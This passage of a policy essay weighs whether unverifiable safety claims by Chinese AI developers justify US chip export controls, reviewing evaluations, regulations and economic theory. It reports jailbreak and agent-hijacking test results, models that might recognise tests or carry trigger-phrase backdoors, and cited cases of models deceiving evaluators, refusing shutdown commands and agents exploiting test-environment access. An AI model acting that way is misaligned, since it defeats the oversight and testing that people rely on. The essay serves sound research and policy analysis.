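# Unverifiable safety claims by AI developers in rival states, and the case for denying them compute

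## The argument and the terms it uses

Since 2022 the United States has used export controls, which are legal limits on selling goods or technology abroad, to restrict China's access to advanced artificial-intelligence (AI) chips and the machines that make them. The chips supply compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. A frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest level of general capability at the time, needs a great deal of compute. Supporters of the controls often appeal to military power or technological lead. A different argument, based on safety, holds that outsiders cannot confirm what a developer in a rival state says about the safety of its models, so they must treat the developer as dangerous even if it is careful, and should keep chips away from it.

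Suppose a Chinese laboratory wants to buy 10,000 H200s, a powerful though no longer leading chip from the American company Nvidia. (Several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about that many by November 2026, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).) The laboratory has published a statement that it tests every new model for dangerous capabilities, such as helping a user make a pathogen or break into a power grid. An official at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses such exports, must decide whether to allow the sale. The statement may well be true, but she cannot visit the laboratory, and neither she nor anyone whose word she trusts knows who ran the tests or what the managers would have done about a bad result.

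The case for refusing the sale on these grounds has five premises:

1. A model's safety depends on practices that outsiders mostly cannot see.
2. A promise to follow those practices is weak evidence, because a careless developer can make it too.
3. Rivalry between states closes the channels that would otherwise supply better evidence.
4. Observers should treat unconfirmed safety as higher risk.
5. Denial, which means withholding compute from a developer because of the state it belongs to, whatever it plans to do with it, is the right response to that risk.

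Premises 1 to 3 are claims of fact. Premise 4 is about how to reason when evidence is missing. Premise 5 is a policy judgement, so someone could accept the first four and still prefer inspections, or conditions on the sale, to a refusal.

Safety practice in premise 1 means the testing, safeguards, security, monitoring and restraint a developer uses to prevent accidents and misuse. Little of it shows in the finished product. If a model refuses to give a nerve-agent recipe, somebody probably trained it to, but outsiders can't see from the model how well the company guards it against theft or whether the company would hold back a release that failed a test. The premise needs the word "mostly" because leading Chinese developers tend to publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*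 (2026) presents the tests of hacking ability that British and American government institutes ran on Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026. The model scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for top American models, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). Those scores are evidence of what the model can do, but not of what Moonshot did before publishing it.

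A safety claim is a developer's statement about its practice or about how its models behave. Such claims are easy to make. If careful and careless laboratories would publish the same claim equally often, reading it gives the official no reason to change her estimate of how careful a laboratory is. In practice, a false claim might be exposed, so a claim is probably at least weak evidence.

Within one country, regulators' audits, court cases, former employees and journalists can provide other evidence about a developer's safety claims. Premise 3 is that little of this evidence crosses the border between rivals. Official contact has certainly been limited. Shortly before the September 2026 summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, NDTV reported that the last US–China talks on AI were in May 2024. Its report also quoted Jiang Tianjiao, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, who described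 China's position as political trust first and dialogue on sensitive technical matters afterwards. This position is nearly circular, because verification, the gathering of evidence that lets a distrustful outsider judge whether a claim is true, is most useful where trust is missing.

Premise 4 can be read in two ways. The modest reading is that a laboratory whose claims nobody has confirmed looks riskier than an identical laboratory whose claims inspectors have confirmed, which hardly anyone would dispute. The strong reading is that the official should reason as if the unconfirmed laboratory were careless. Justifying a refusal to sell chips requires something closer to the strong reading. To get there from the modest one, the official would have to add assumptions about how common careless laboratories are and how much damage one of them could do. Premise 5 also assumes that refusing the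 chips would lower the risk and that nothing less drastic would work as well.

### Practice, disclosure, verification and perceived risk

People who argue about whether a laboratory "is safe" often confuse its actual practice, its disclosed practice, its verified practice and its perceived risk. If a laboratory spends three weeks testing a new model for help with biological weapons, finds a problem and delays the release by a month to fix it, that is its actual practice. Its disclosed practice is what it reports, in this case two sentences in the release notes that mention "extensive testing" and leave out the delay. A foreign institute then downloads the model, repeats some of the tests and gets refusals. The verified practice covers even less, because outsiders have confirmed only that the published model refuses certain requests. They don't know about the delay, which was the best evidence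 of the laboratory's restraint. Finally, the official in Washington puts the chance of serious harm from this laboratory at, say, one in ten. This is the perceived risk, the probability that an observer assigns on the evidence available to her, and the actual risk may be higher or lower.

The verification gap is the difference between what the developer does and what outsiders can confirm. More disclosure does not necessarily narrow it. If the developer replaced a two-sentence statement with a hundred pages that nobody could check, the gap would stay the same. Closing the gap does not always help the developer, because inspectors might confirm that it is careless.

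Attitudes to risk can also shift without any change in practice, disclosure or verification. For example, a scandal involving a chip company executive could prompt politicians to call for stricter export controls, even if it revealed nothing new about how Chinese laboratories test their models.

### Accidents and deliberate use

The official might fear an accident or deliberate use. An accident is harm the developer did not want, such as when the model escapes its operators' control or a criminal gets help from it because its safeguards were weak. Deliberate use is harm that a hostile state intends and causes with a model that works as its developer hoped, such as a cyberattack on another country's hospitals.

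Safety practice directly affects the risk of accidents. It has much less effect on the risk of deliberate use and could even increase it, because a model is more useful to an army that can rely on it and control it. Confirmation of the laboratory's testing ought to reassure the official about accidents, but it should do little to ease any worry about the People's Liberation Army. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026) repeats a Reuters report that a Chinese university with deep ties to the army bought H200s in October 2026 despite being on a US export blacklist. Such news adds to the fear of deliberate use, which no amount of model testing would relieve.

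The two fears overlap in one case, since a state could order a careful laboratory to strip the safeguards from a model or hand it over. Inspectors who confirmed the laboratory's past practice would not rule this out, because the laboratory decided on the testing but the state would give the order.

### Why governments reach for chips

Training a frontier model takes skilled researchers, large amounts of data, good methods and compute. Governments have little control over the first three. More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China, according to a podcast episode from 80,000 Hours, a careers non-profit. The episode's author favours making AI safe before making it more powerful, even if that means slowing down. According to the same episode, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia in 2025 with suitcases that each held 15 hard drives of training data.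 They could not get the chips they needed at home, so they had rented about 300 servers full of Nvidia chips in Malaysia, where they planned to train a model and then fly home with it.

Advanced chips are hard to make, and very few companies can supply what is needed to make them. Only ASML, a Dutch firm, builds the most advanced chipmaking machines, and the US and Dutch governments have blocked their sale to China since 2019. AI chips also need specialized fast memory, which US rules have kept from China since December 2024. Huawei, China's leading chip designer, used Chinese-made memory in only about 16% of its AI chips for 2026. 80,000 Hours estimates that American production of AI computing power is about 50 times China's, and that the US has about 16 times as much available in total.

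The second ratio is so much smaller than the first because China gets around restrictions on chips. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that China gets 24% of its AI computing power by renting chips in other countries and about 22% from smuggled chips. Chinese developers also gain capability through distillation, in which a developer trains its own model to imitate a stronger model's answers. Researchers cited by 80,000 Hours estimate that, based on compute alone, Chinese models should trail by about 13 months, roughly twice the observed lag. Governments can withhold chips more effectively than any other input, but not completely.

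A government that withholds compute also has to decide whether the refusal depends on who the buyer is (a control aimed at an actor) or on what the buyer does with the chips (a control aimed at an activity). The US rule on remote access, in force since 19 November 2026, is mainly aimed at an actor. BIS (2026) announced it as a way to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China or another listed country. That is the capacity of about 750 H200s. The requirement would not apply if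 a Norwegian company rented the same machines to train the same model for its own use.

The rule contains some elements of activity control. It exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that picks products and videos for users, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). It also covers the use of rented compute to train models for entities from the listed countries, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes. The exemption looks hard to police. Alibaba and ByteDance both rent Nvidia capacity in Malaysia, and according to Mint they build advanced models alongside their commercial businesses. Applying an activity control requires knowing what is running on the chips, so it faces the same verification gap. An actor control requires only knowing who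 owns the customer, which is probably a good part of its appeal, but it treats careful and careless Chinese laboratories alike.

The official with the H200 application would apply an earlier rule, which BIS published in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January. It moved the H200 and comparable chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China and Macau. The exporter must certify that American customers will not face a shortage, and that shipments to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it ships to customers in the United States. The buyer must screen its own customers so that unauthorised parties cannot use the chips remotely. An independent American laboratory must check the chips' technical specifications. BIS's summary of the conditions includes no other independent testing and no requirement about how the buyer tests its models.

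At the end of 2026, the United States withholds Nvidia's Blackwell and newer Rubin chips from China but is willing to license the H200, which is two generations behind Rubin, along with AMD's MI325X and weaker chips. Supply has still been unsteady. By a congressional committee's count, the US government approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, but Beijing has restricted imports to protect its own industry, and around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland. On 17 November Nvidia disclosed, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China (The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*). Estimates of how far Chinese models trail range from three to eight months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and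 Innovation produced the eight-month estimate after testing DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April (NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*). The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* reported that DeepSeek conceded three to six months, and found this broadly consistent with other estimates of about seven. Both the US government and DeepSeek have an interest in the answer, and six or seven months is a fair working figure.

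### The question of motive

Somebody can sincerely hold all five premises and still support denial for another reason. Suppose inspectors spent a year at the Chinese laboratory, with access to its sites, chips, records and models, and reported that its whole statement was true. The official would then approve the sale if the verification gap was her reason for hesitating. If she still refused, she had another reason, perhaps fear of what the Chinese state would do with a capable model or a wish to stay ahead, and the unconfirmed statement was at most a supporting consideration.

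Suppose instead that a laboratory in an allied state publishes the same two sentences, also unconfirmed, and wants the same 10,000 chips. Approving that sale would not necessarily be inconsistent, because the ally's courts, press and regulators might give the official evidence that she cannot get from China. But if she had no such evidence about this laboratory and sold to it anyway, it would be hard to maintain that she refused to sell to China because evidence was missing.

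The best-known advocates on each side have reasons that do not depend on anyone's safety testing. Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, wants democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible", as quoted by NDTV. Huang, whose company profits from chip sales, argues that a ban would push China to build up its own chip industry. Neither man would obviously have to change his mind if inspectors confirmed the developers' safety claims. It is less clear whether the officials, legislators and voters who support withholding chips would still do so if outsiders could confirm those claims.

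## What outsiders can learn about a Chinese developer's safety

Premise 1, that a model's safety depends on practices outsiders mostly cannot see, is truer of some safety claims than of others. The laboratory that wants the H200s could make at least four kinds of claim, and they get harder to check as one goes down this table:

| What the claim is about | Example | How an outsider could check it |
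|---|---|---|
| The model's behaviour | "Our model refuses to help with nerve agents." | Download the model, if it is open-weight, and ask it |
| Test results | "The model scored below our danger threshold." | Repeat the test, if the company has described it well enough |
| Internal process | "Our safety team can stop a release." | Look for indirect traces, such as accounts from staff |
| Future conduct | "We will stop training if a model becomes too dangerous." | Wait and see |

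Outsiders know a lot about how Chinese models behave because many of them are open-weight. They know much less about the subjects in the table's other rows.

### How the models behave

Testers find out whether a model will help with wrongdoing by sending it requests it ought to refuse, such as requests for malware or a phishing email, and counting how often it complies. They then repeat the requests with a jailbreak, which is wording designed to get around the model's training to refuse.

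In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that later tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. In one widely quoted result, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests that used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the US reference models. CAISI rated R1-0528 the most secure of the three DeepSeek models.

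CAISI also tested the models as agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, by exposing them to malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow those instructions than agents built on US frontier models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

CAISI is not neutral. It and BIS both belong to the Commerce Department, so the same department evaluates China's models and decides whether to license chips for China. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, called the work an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said relying on foreign AI is dangerous. But anyone with enough hardware can download R1-0528 and run a similar test, which limits how far CAISI could distort its results without being caught. Researchers from Cisco, which sells security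 products, and the University of Pennsylvania had already found the same weakness in an earlier DeepSeek model, R1. In early 2025 they tried 50 jailbreak prompts on it. The model blocked none of them, as Fortune (2025) reported, while OpenAI's o1-preview failed to block 26%.

CAISI's later work on Chinese models gives a less uniform picture, and some of it has no bearing on safeguards at all. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025, it measured capability, as it did with V4 Pro the following April. It returned to safeguards with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, and judged them "mixed". CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers three tests that came out quite differently:

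- **Hacking.** CAISI wrote 30 requests with a plainly malicious purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But CAISI also gave the model ten tasks in which it had to build a working attack on a piece of software step by step, without any stated bad intent, and it never refused.
- **Biology.** GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions less often than the other Chinese models in the test, but much more often than the American ones. CAISI scored whether the model answered and in how much detail, without checking whether the answers were right.
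- **Hijacking.** CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks on agents built with GLM-5.2, and none succeeded. The model also held out longer than other open-weight models against attacks that CAISI's software refined by trial and error, though not as long as the closed American models.

The samples are small. Each of the 30 requests counts for more than three percentage points, and the trial-and-error attacks covered a single malicious task. Still, the gap is large between Z.ai's model, which refused most openly malicious requests under a jailbreak, and DeepSeek's, which complied with 94% of them. This shows that safeguards vary a lot between Chinese companies, but not that they have improved in general, since the models come from different companies and CAISI may not have used the same requests for both.

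A more serious difficulty is that CAISI tested the American and Chinese models under different conditions. A developer can train a model to refuse requests, and it can also run filters that screen what goes into the model and what comes out. CAISI tested the American models with those filters on, as the public gets them. It tested the Chinese models without filters, because somebody who downloads an open-weight model and runs it at home gets none. That seems a fair way to measure what a criminal could obtain, but a less fair way to measure how careful Z.ai is, since the company may filter requests on its own service, which CAISI did not test. CAISI warned that results there might differ. The 94% figure is open to the same doubt, because CAISI also ran DeepSeek's models on local machines, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

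For DeepSeek, at least, filters on the company's service do not seem to stop jailbreaks. In 2026, FAR.AI, a safety research non-profit, tested V4 Pro with requests about terrorism, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The model refused every direct request, but FAR.AI reported in *Security Stress Test* that low-skill attackers got past its safeguards 98–100% of the time in every domain. One jailbreak that worked was already public, written for V4 Pro's predecessor, and needed no changes. According to FAR.AI, anyone with access to the model through DeepSeek's programming interface could use it.

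The evidence on Moonshot's Kimi models is similar but thinner. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), an essay in favour of tighter export controls, reports that an independent assessment published in April 2026 found that Kimi K2.5 failed to refuse CBRN-related requests far more often than US frontier models did. Anthropic competes with Moonshot and does not give the rates, so its report is evidence of a difference but not of its size.

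NIST reported that when the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 three months later, its safeguards did not stop it from trying to build exploits or carry out offensive operations. In one of ten attempts, K3 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network had no active defenders, and the institutes ran only some of their usual tests because of how the model was hosted. Because the British institute took part, the finding is harder to attribute to American commercial or political interest.

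All of these tests measure how easily someone can talk a model into helping. CAISI notes that users of an open-weight model can instead remove its tendency to refuse by altering its parameters, however well it resists jailbreaks, and treats its own results as a lower bound on how easy misuse is. This applies to gpt-oss as much as to GLM-5.2. Refusal tests on an open-weight model are therefore better evidence of its developer's effort than of the danger from a skilled attacker.

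### When a model may recognise the test

Suppose a model refuses all 30 malicious requests. If it behaves the same way when no one is testing it, the result is good evidence of how it will treat the public. But if it can tell a test from ordinary use, a model that would misbehave in use might pass as easily as one that wouldn't, and the tester would learn almost nothing. Chinese officials take this possibility seriously. The latest version of the government-guided AI Safety Governance Framework, released in September 2026, includes an analysis of real cases in which models deceived evaluators or refused commands to shut down, according to OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, a Korean commentary.

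The problem weakens reassuring results much more than alarming ones. If R1-0528 had recognised CAISI's requests as a test, it should have refused more often, so recognition is a poor explanation for the 94%. On capability tests, low scores deserve more suspicion than high ones. Kimi K3's low score for building exploits is reassuring only if the model was trying. There is no sign that it wasn't, but the score alone can't be used to tell.

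Testers can make it harder for a model to recognise that it is being tested by keeping their questions private and their settings realistic. CAISI does some of both. Its hijacking test, for example, uses a simulated workspace full of invented emails and calendar entries. This helps less if the developer, or a state that gives it orders, has trained the model to behave well until it meets a particular phrase, because the tester would have to guess the phrase. An official reviewing a licence application can therefore learn from tests of a downloaded model that it is badly protected, but cannot establish that it is safe.

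### What developers publish about their own tests

A developer tests its models far more than outsiders can, because it has access to unreleased versions and its own filters. If it published the results, outsiders could at least look for mistakes and try to repeat the work. Chinese companies have been slow to publish. Anthropic states that as of 2025 only 3 of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results, and that none had disclosed evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, found that 5 of China's 10 leading AI firms reported safety evaluation results between June 2025 and May 2026, according to NDTV's *As US Warns Of AI Risks, China Calls It 'Fear Marketing'*.

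These figures don't necessarily show a rise from 23% to 50% in about a year, because one count covers 13 laboratories and the other covers 10, and the periods may overlap. If the first count had left out three companies that published nothing, the share would have been 30% with no extra publications. The definition of a safety evaluation could also differ. For example, a test of whether a chatbot insults its users might count in one study and not in the other. The safest reading is that in both counts at least half of the leading Chinese developers published nothing.

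Whether any Chinese laboratory has published CBRN results also depends on which laboratories count. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory released *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a technical report on its tests for seven kinds of severe risk, including biological and chemical risks, hacking, manipulation and uncontrolled AI research by AI systems. The report found that no model had crossed the laboratory's "red lines", the thresholds it treats as intolerable. The laboratory is a public research institute, so someone counting only commercial developers could reasonably leave it out. But its report shows that some people in China know how to run such tests and are willing to publish the results.

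Counts of companies don't show how models from the same company differ. Late in 2025, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, noted that Z.ai had begun to share more about how it assesses risk. When CAISI examined Z.ai's GLM-5.2 the following summer, it found that the company had reported no results for safeguards, agent security or hacking capability.

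A company can also report accurate results and still mislead. V4 Pro was about two months behind the leading American models by DeepSeek's own figures, but eight months behind by CAISI's. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's score on one public set of difficult science questions, so the company had not simply made its numbers up. The estimates differed because DeepSeek had selected benchmarks on which its model did well, whereas CAISI had fixed its list in advance and included private questions that no developer could have trained on. NIST published this as a comparison of capability, but a developer could choose its safety tests in the same way, and an outsider who only checked the published numbers would find nothing wrong.

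Other organisations in China also publish tests. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for hacking. The finding deserves some weight because a state institute has little reason to exaggerate the faults of its own country's leading developers.

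CAICT is a less useful source on the most severe risks. Its first safety benchmark, in April 2024, covered topics such as whether a model seeks power. By early 2025 its published update covered only hallucination, models' tendency to make things up, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. In 2026 CAICT invited companies to register their models for a new round of assessments, after which it would issue certificates and publicise results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. But CAICT has mostly withheld the names of the models in which it found high risks, and if registration is voluntary, companies that expect to do badly can choose not to register.

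Concordia runs its own tests and identifies the developers whose models it tests. Its monitoring platform tracks models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, for hacking, biological and chemical risks and loss of control. Concordia explains in *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* that it set up the platform because developers' assessments of themselves lack common standards and independent verification. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. By August several models had crossed one of its key thresholds, according to its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. These findings cover developers inside and outside China, so they don't assess Chinese companies in particular, but they show that a tester in Beijing can publish unwelcome results about frontier models.

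### Ratings that cover several countries

Some evaluators have tried to grade American, Chinese and European companies on the same scale. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI (American), DeepSeek (Chinese) and Mistral (French), and the institute called weak safety "a global problem, not a regional one". This complicates deciding chip sales by nationality, because a buyer's country gives some indication of its grade but doesn't separate the companies that failed from the rest.

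A company's country mattered more at the top of the ranking. In the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025), no Chinese company placed in the top three. Reviewers still commended several practices that Chinese law requires, such as labelling AI-generated content and reporting incidents. They also complained that the external reviews commissioned by companies, in China and elsewhere, were not truly independent.

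These ratings combine safety practice with disclosure, because reviewers can only grade what they can see. For the 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute looked for a safety framework from each of eight companies, meaning a document that sets out which test results would make the company change course. *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) and *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) list one from each of the five American developers and none from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. A company that kept a good framework private would have received the same entry as a company with no framework. In its 2026 edition, the institute judged that even the published frameworks "have weak teeth", since some lack numerical thresholds or clear authority to make decisions. A company that publishes a framework gets some credit before anyone knows whether its managers follow it.

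### What stays inside the company

Experts tried hard to check one of DeepSeek's claims, and their attempt is the easiest place to see how much outsiders can learn about a company's internal process. DeepSeek said it had trained its model on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with the export controls of the time. Many people wondered whether the company had secretly used better chips, or more of them. Researchers at the University of Virginia examined the question in April 2025.

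Outside researchers calculated that DeepSeek's published training methods could have produced the reported efficiency on the chips the company said it used. So the claim was plausible, and they found no technical evidence that DeepSeek had evaded the export controls. But they could not independently confirm the claim because it is hard to work backwards from a finished model to the machines that trained it, as the University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (2025) explains. If DeepSeek had used 10,000 better chips and written the same paper, the model people downloaded could have looked the same.

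The researchers considered buying the same H800s, rebuilding DeepSeek's software and checking whether training sped up by the expected factor of about 45. This would have been slow and expensive. Even if it had succeeded completely, it would have shown only that 2,048 H800s were enough, and DeepSeek could still have used something else. They suggested looking for indirect clues instead, such as how much power a company uses, what materials it buys and whom it employs.

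Claims about safety practice are mostly harder to check than claims about hardware. Thousands of chips draw electricity, take up space and come from a supplier who may keep records, but a rule that the safety team can stop a release leaves no such evidence. If the team has never stopped one, outsiders can't tell whether every model was safe enough or whether everyone understood that the rule was for show. To find out, they would need to see internal messages or talk to people involved in the release decisions.

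Few insiders have a safe way to talk. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, reports in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that many Chinese laboratories withhold the details of their internal safety tests and have no whistleblower policies. He asked whether a Chinese company would tell the public if its agents attacked an outside organisation, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, and searched the laboratories' technical papers for what they had already admitted. The papers describe agents that exploited network access their test environments allowed and, in some cases, crashed internal infrastructure. None describes an agent breaking out of a properly secured environment or harming an outside party.

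The admissions are some evidence of candor, because a company that wrote papers only to look good would probably have left them out. The absence of anything worse could mean that nothing worse has happened, that it happened and nobody noticed, or that the companies kept quiet about it.

Chinese developers' silence about safety may not be entirely their choice. Z.ai published a list of software vulnerabilities that GLM-5.3 had found, and said the list included only those already public. The list later disappeared from the company's website, which now directs readers to state vulnerability databases for future findings. Chinese rules dictate how companies disclose such flaws, and Colville takes this as a sign that disclosure depends on the government even when a laboratory is willing to disclose.

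Outsiders can also learn from interviews. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, based on conversations at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, concluded that Chinese frontier laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of complying with rules and not as a research priority of their own. Such accounts of what laboratories do in practice are rare, but this one is second-hand and general. Several interviewees also argued that American compute restrictions leave laboratories with less compute for safety testing, though anyone who wants more chips has a reason to argue this, whether or not it is true.

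### What Chinese law requires, and who gets to see it

Chinese laboratories operate under state supervision. NDTV reports that developers must register their models and get the authorities' approval before release, and a 2025 regulation requires them to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the state. Officials have also drafted a cybercrime law that would make companies monitor their models and prevent people from using them to write malicious code. Because the authorities can block a release, they can presumably demand evidence first, so they may already have some of the information a foreign official would want about a laboratory. But developers have no duty to inform the public about incidents, and a foreigner can learn little from an approval without knowing what the examiners looked for.

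According to Asia Society, Chinese regulators focus more on information security and on whether a model's output complies with state content rules than on catastrophic misuse or loss of control. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and in this setting it has a strong political element. Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) describes research that found that China's technical standards for generative AI increasingly include political requirements. No Chinese law requires a developer to test whether its model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. A model might therefore pass a strict Chinese review because it avoids sensitive political events, even though the reviewers never asked it about pathogens.

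The government deals with the more extreme risks mainly through guidance. On 14 September 2026 a national standards committee, TC260, released AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The committee drew it up under the direction of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main regulator of the internet and AI, with help from research institutes and companies, and had published earlier versions in 2024 and 2025. The new version grades risk on a five-level scale and covers agents and robots separately. It recommends that every agent have its own identity and only the permissions it needs, and that a human approve high-risk actions. It also classifies the disruption of supply chains by other countries' export controls as a safety risk inherent in AI, according to OhmyNews. By that reasoning, refusing the H200s would make Chinese AI less safe.

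China's AI Safety Governance Framework gives inspectors nothing to enforce. Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment (2025) described version 2.0 as not binding, though they thought it might preview later standards and regulations. A Foreign Ministry spokesman likewise presented version 3.0 as recommendations, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* interprets the yearly updates as the Cyberspace Administration's way of keeping its influence without rushing into new binding law.

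Recommendations can become national standards and then rules for particular industries, but this has not yet happened much for frontier risks. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* notes that China's first national standards on AI security dealt with current harms. *AI Safety in China #23* reports that an AI provision added to the Cybersecurity Law supports better risk monitoring but places no new binding obligations on developers. But Zhou Bowen, who heads the Shanghai laboratory and chairs TC260's working group on AI safety, used the group's first meeting to call for anticipating frontier risks and exploring ways for countries to recognise each other's evaluation results, according to *AI Safety in China #26*. With such recognition, American officials might give some weight to tests done in Shanghai.

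In December 2024 DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies signed a set of Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found strongly similar to efforts by developers elsewhere. They closely resemble the commitments that AI companies from several countries made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Companies restated them in July 2025 with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks and international cooperation, but DeepSeek was absent. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that no Chinese company that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them by then, though compliance elsewhere was also patchy. It proposes watching whether Chinese developers keep their word as an indicator of how seriously China takes safety. That is a sensible test, but it works only for promises with a visible result, such as publishing a framework. Signing a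 promise to test models thoroughly before release doesn't make it easier for outsiders to check whether a company has done so.

The restated commitments were issued in the name of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), whose Chinese name translates as "research network". It was launched in February 2025 as China's self-described counterpart to the AI safety institutes in Britain, the United States and elsewhere (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). CnAISDA gives foreign institutes a body to talk to, which they lacked before. But talking to it is no substitute for testing, and its endorsement of a commitment does not show that the signatories have carried it out.

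### Poor practice and poor disclosure

Anthropic's case against Chinese developers mixes evidence about what they do with evidence about what they publish. Anthropic writes that growing concern among Chinese researchers "has not translated into safety practices on par with labs in the US". Its first evidence is that only 3 of 13 laboratories had published test results. A laboratory might publish nothing because it ran no tests, because the results were bad, because nobody asked for them or because officials told it not to. Only the first two would be reasons to think its models are more dangerous.

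Z.ai reported no results on agent security for GLM-5.2, but when CAISI ran its own test, none of the public hijacking attacks worked. An observer who judged the company by counting its publications would have mistaken a gap in disclosure for poor performance on this point. Z.ai may have trained the model carefully against such attacks, or the resistance may have been a by-product of something else.

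The case against DeepSeek is stronger, because a public jailbreak for its old model still worked on V4 Pro. Either DeepSeek didn't test the new model against a known attack, or it did and released the model without an effective fix. Both are poor practice, and outsiders could find this out without an inspection. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 build software exploits when asked, which is more ambiguous evidence. People who defend computer systems need the same help as people who attack them, so a developer might allow it on purpose.

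These findings mostly concern misuse by the public and reveal little about a company's security or restraint. Even visible restraint can be hard to interpret. In September 2026, Concordia's newsletter covered Z.ai's decision to release GLM-5.3 in stages. A company might do that because of a worrying test result, or because it lacks the chips to serve everyone at once. Outsiders could observe the stages but had to rely on Z.ai's explanation for them.

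## How an unconfirmed promise should change an estimate of risk

The laboratory's statement should reassure the official only to the extent that careful laboratories make such statements more often than careless ones. Economists have worked out how large that difference can be when the speaker wants something from the listener. Their results mostly support premise 2, that a promise is weak evidence, but give much less support to premise 4, that observers should treat unconfirmed safety as higher risk.

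### Promises that cost nothing

Economists call a message cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing to send it and the listener cannot check it. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, give the example of a job applicant, Sally, who knows her own ability when the employer doesn't. The employer has a demanding job that suits an able person and an undemanding job that suits a less able one. If Sally would be miserable in the wrong job, she has no reason to lie, and the employer can ask her which one suits her. But if the demanding job pays better and she wants it whatever her ability, she will claim to be able either way, so the employer learns nothing from her claim.

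A laboratory applying for chips wants the licence whether or not it is careful, just as a job applicant may want the better-paid job whatever her ability. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of a course at MIT, gives this kind of preference as a standard case in which talk is uninformative in every equilibrium, meaning every pattern of behaviour that neither side would gain by abandoning alone.

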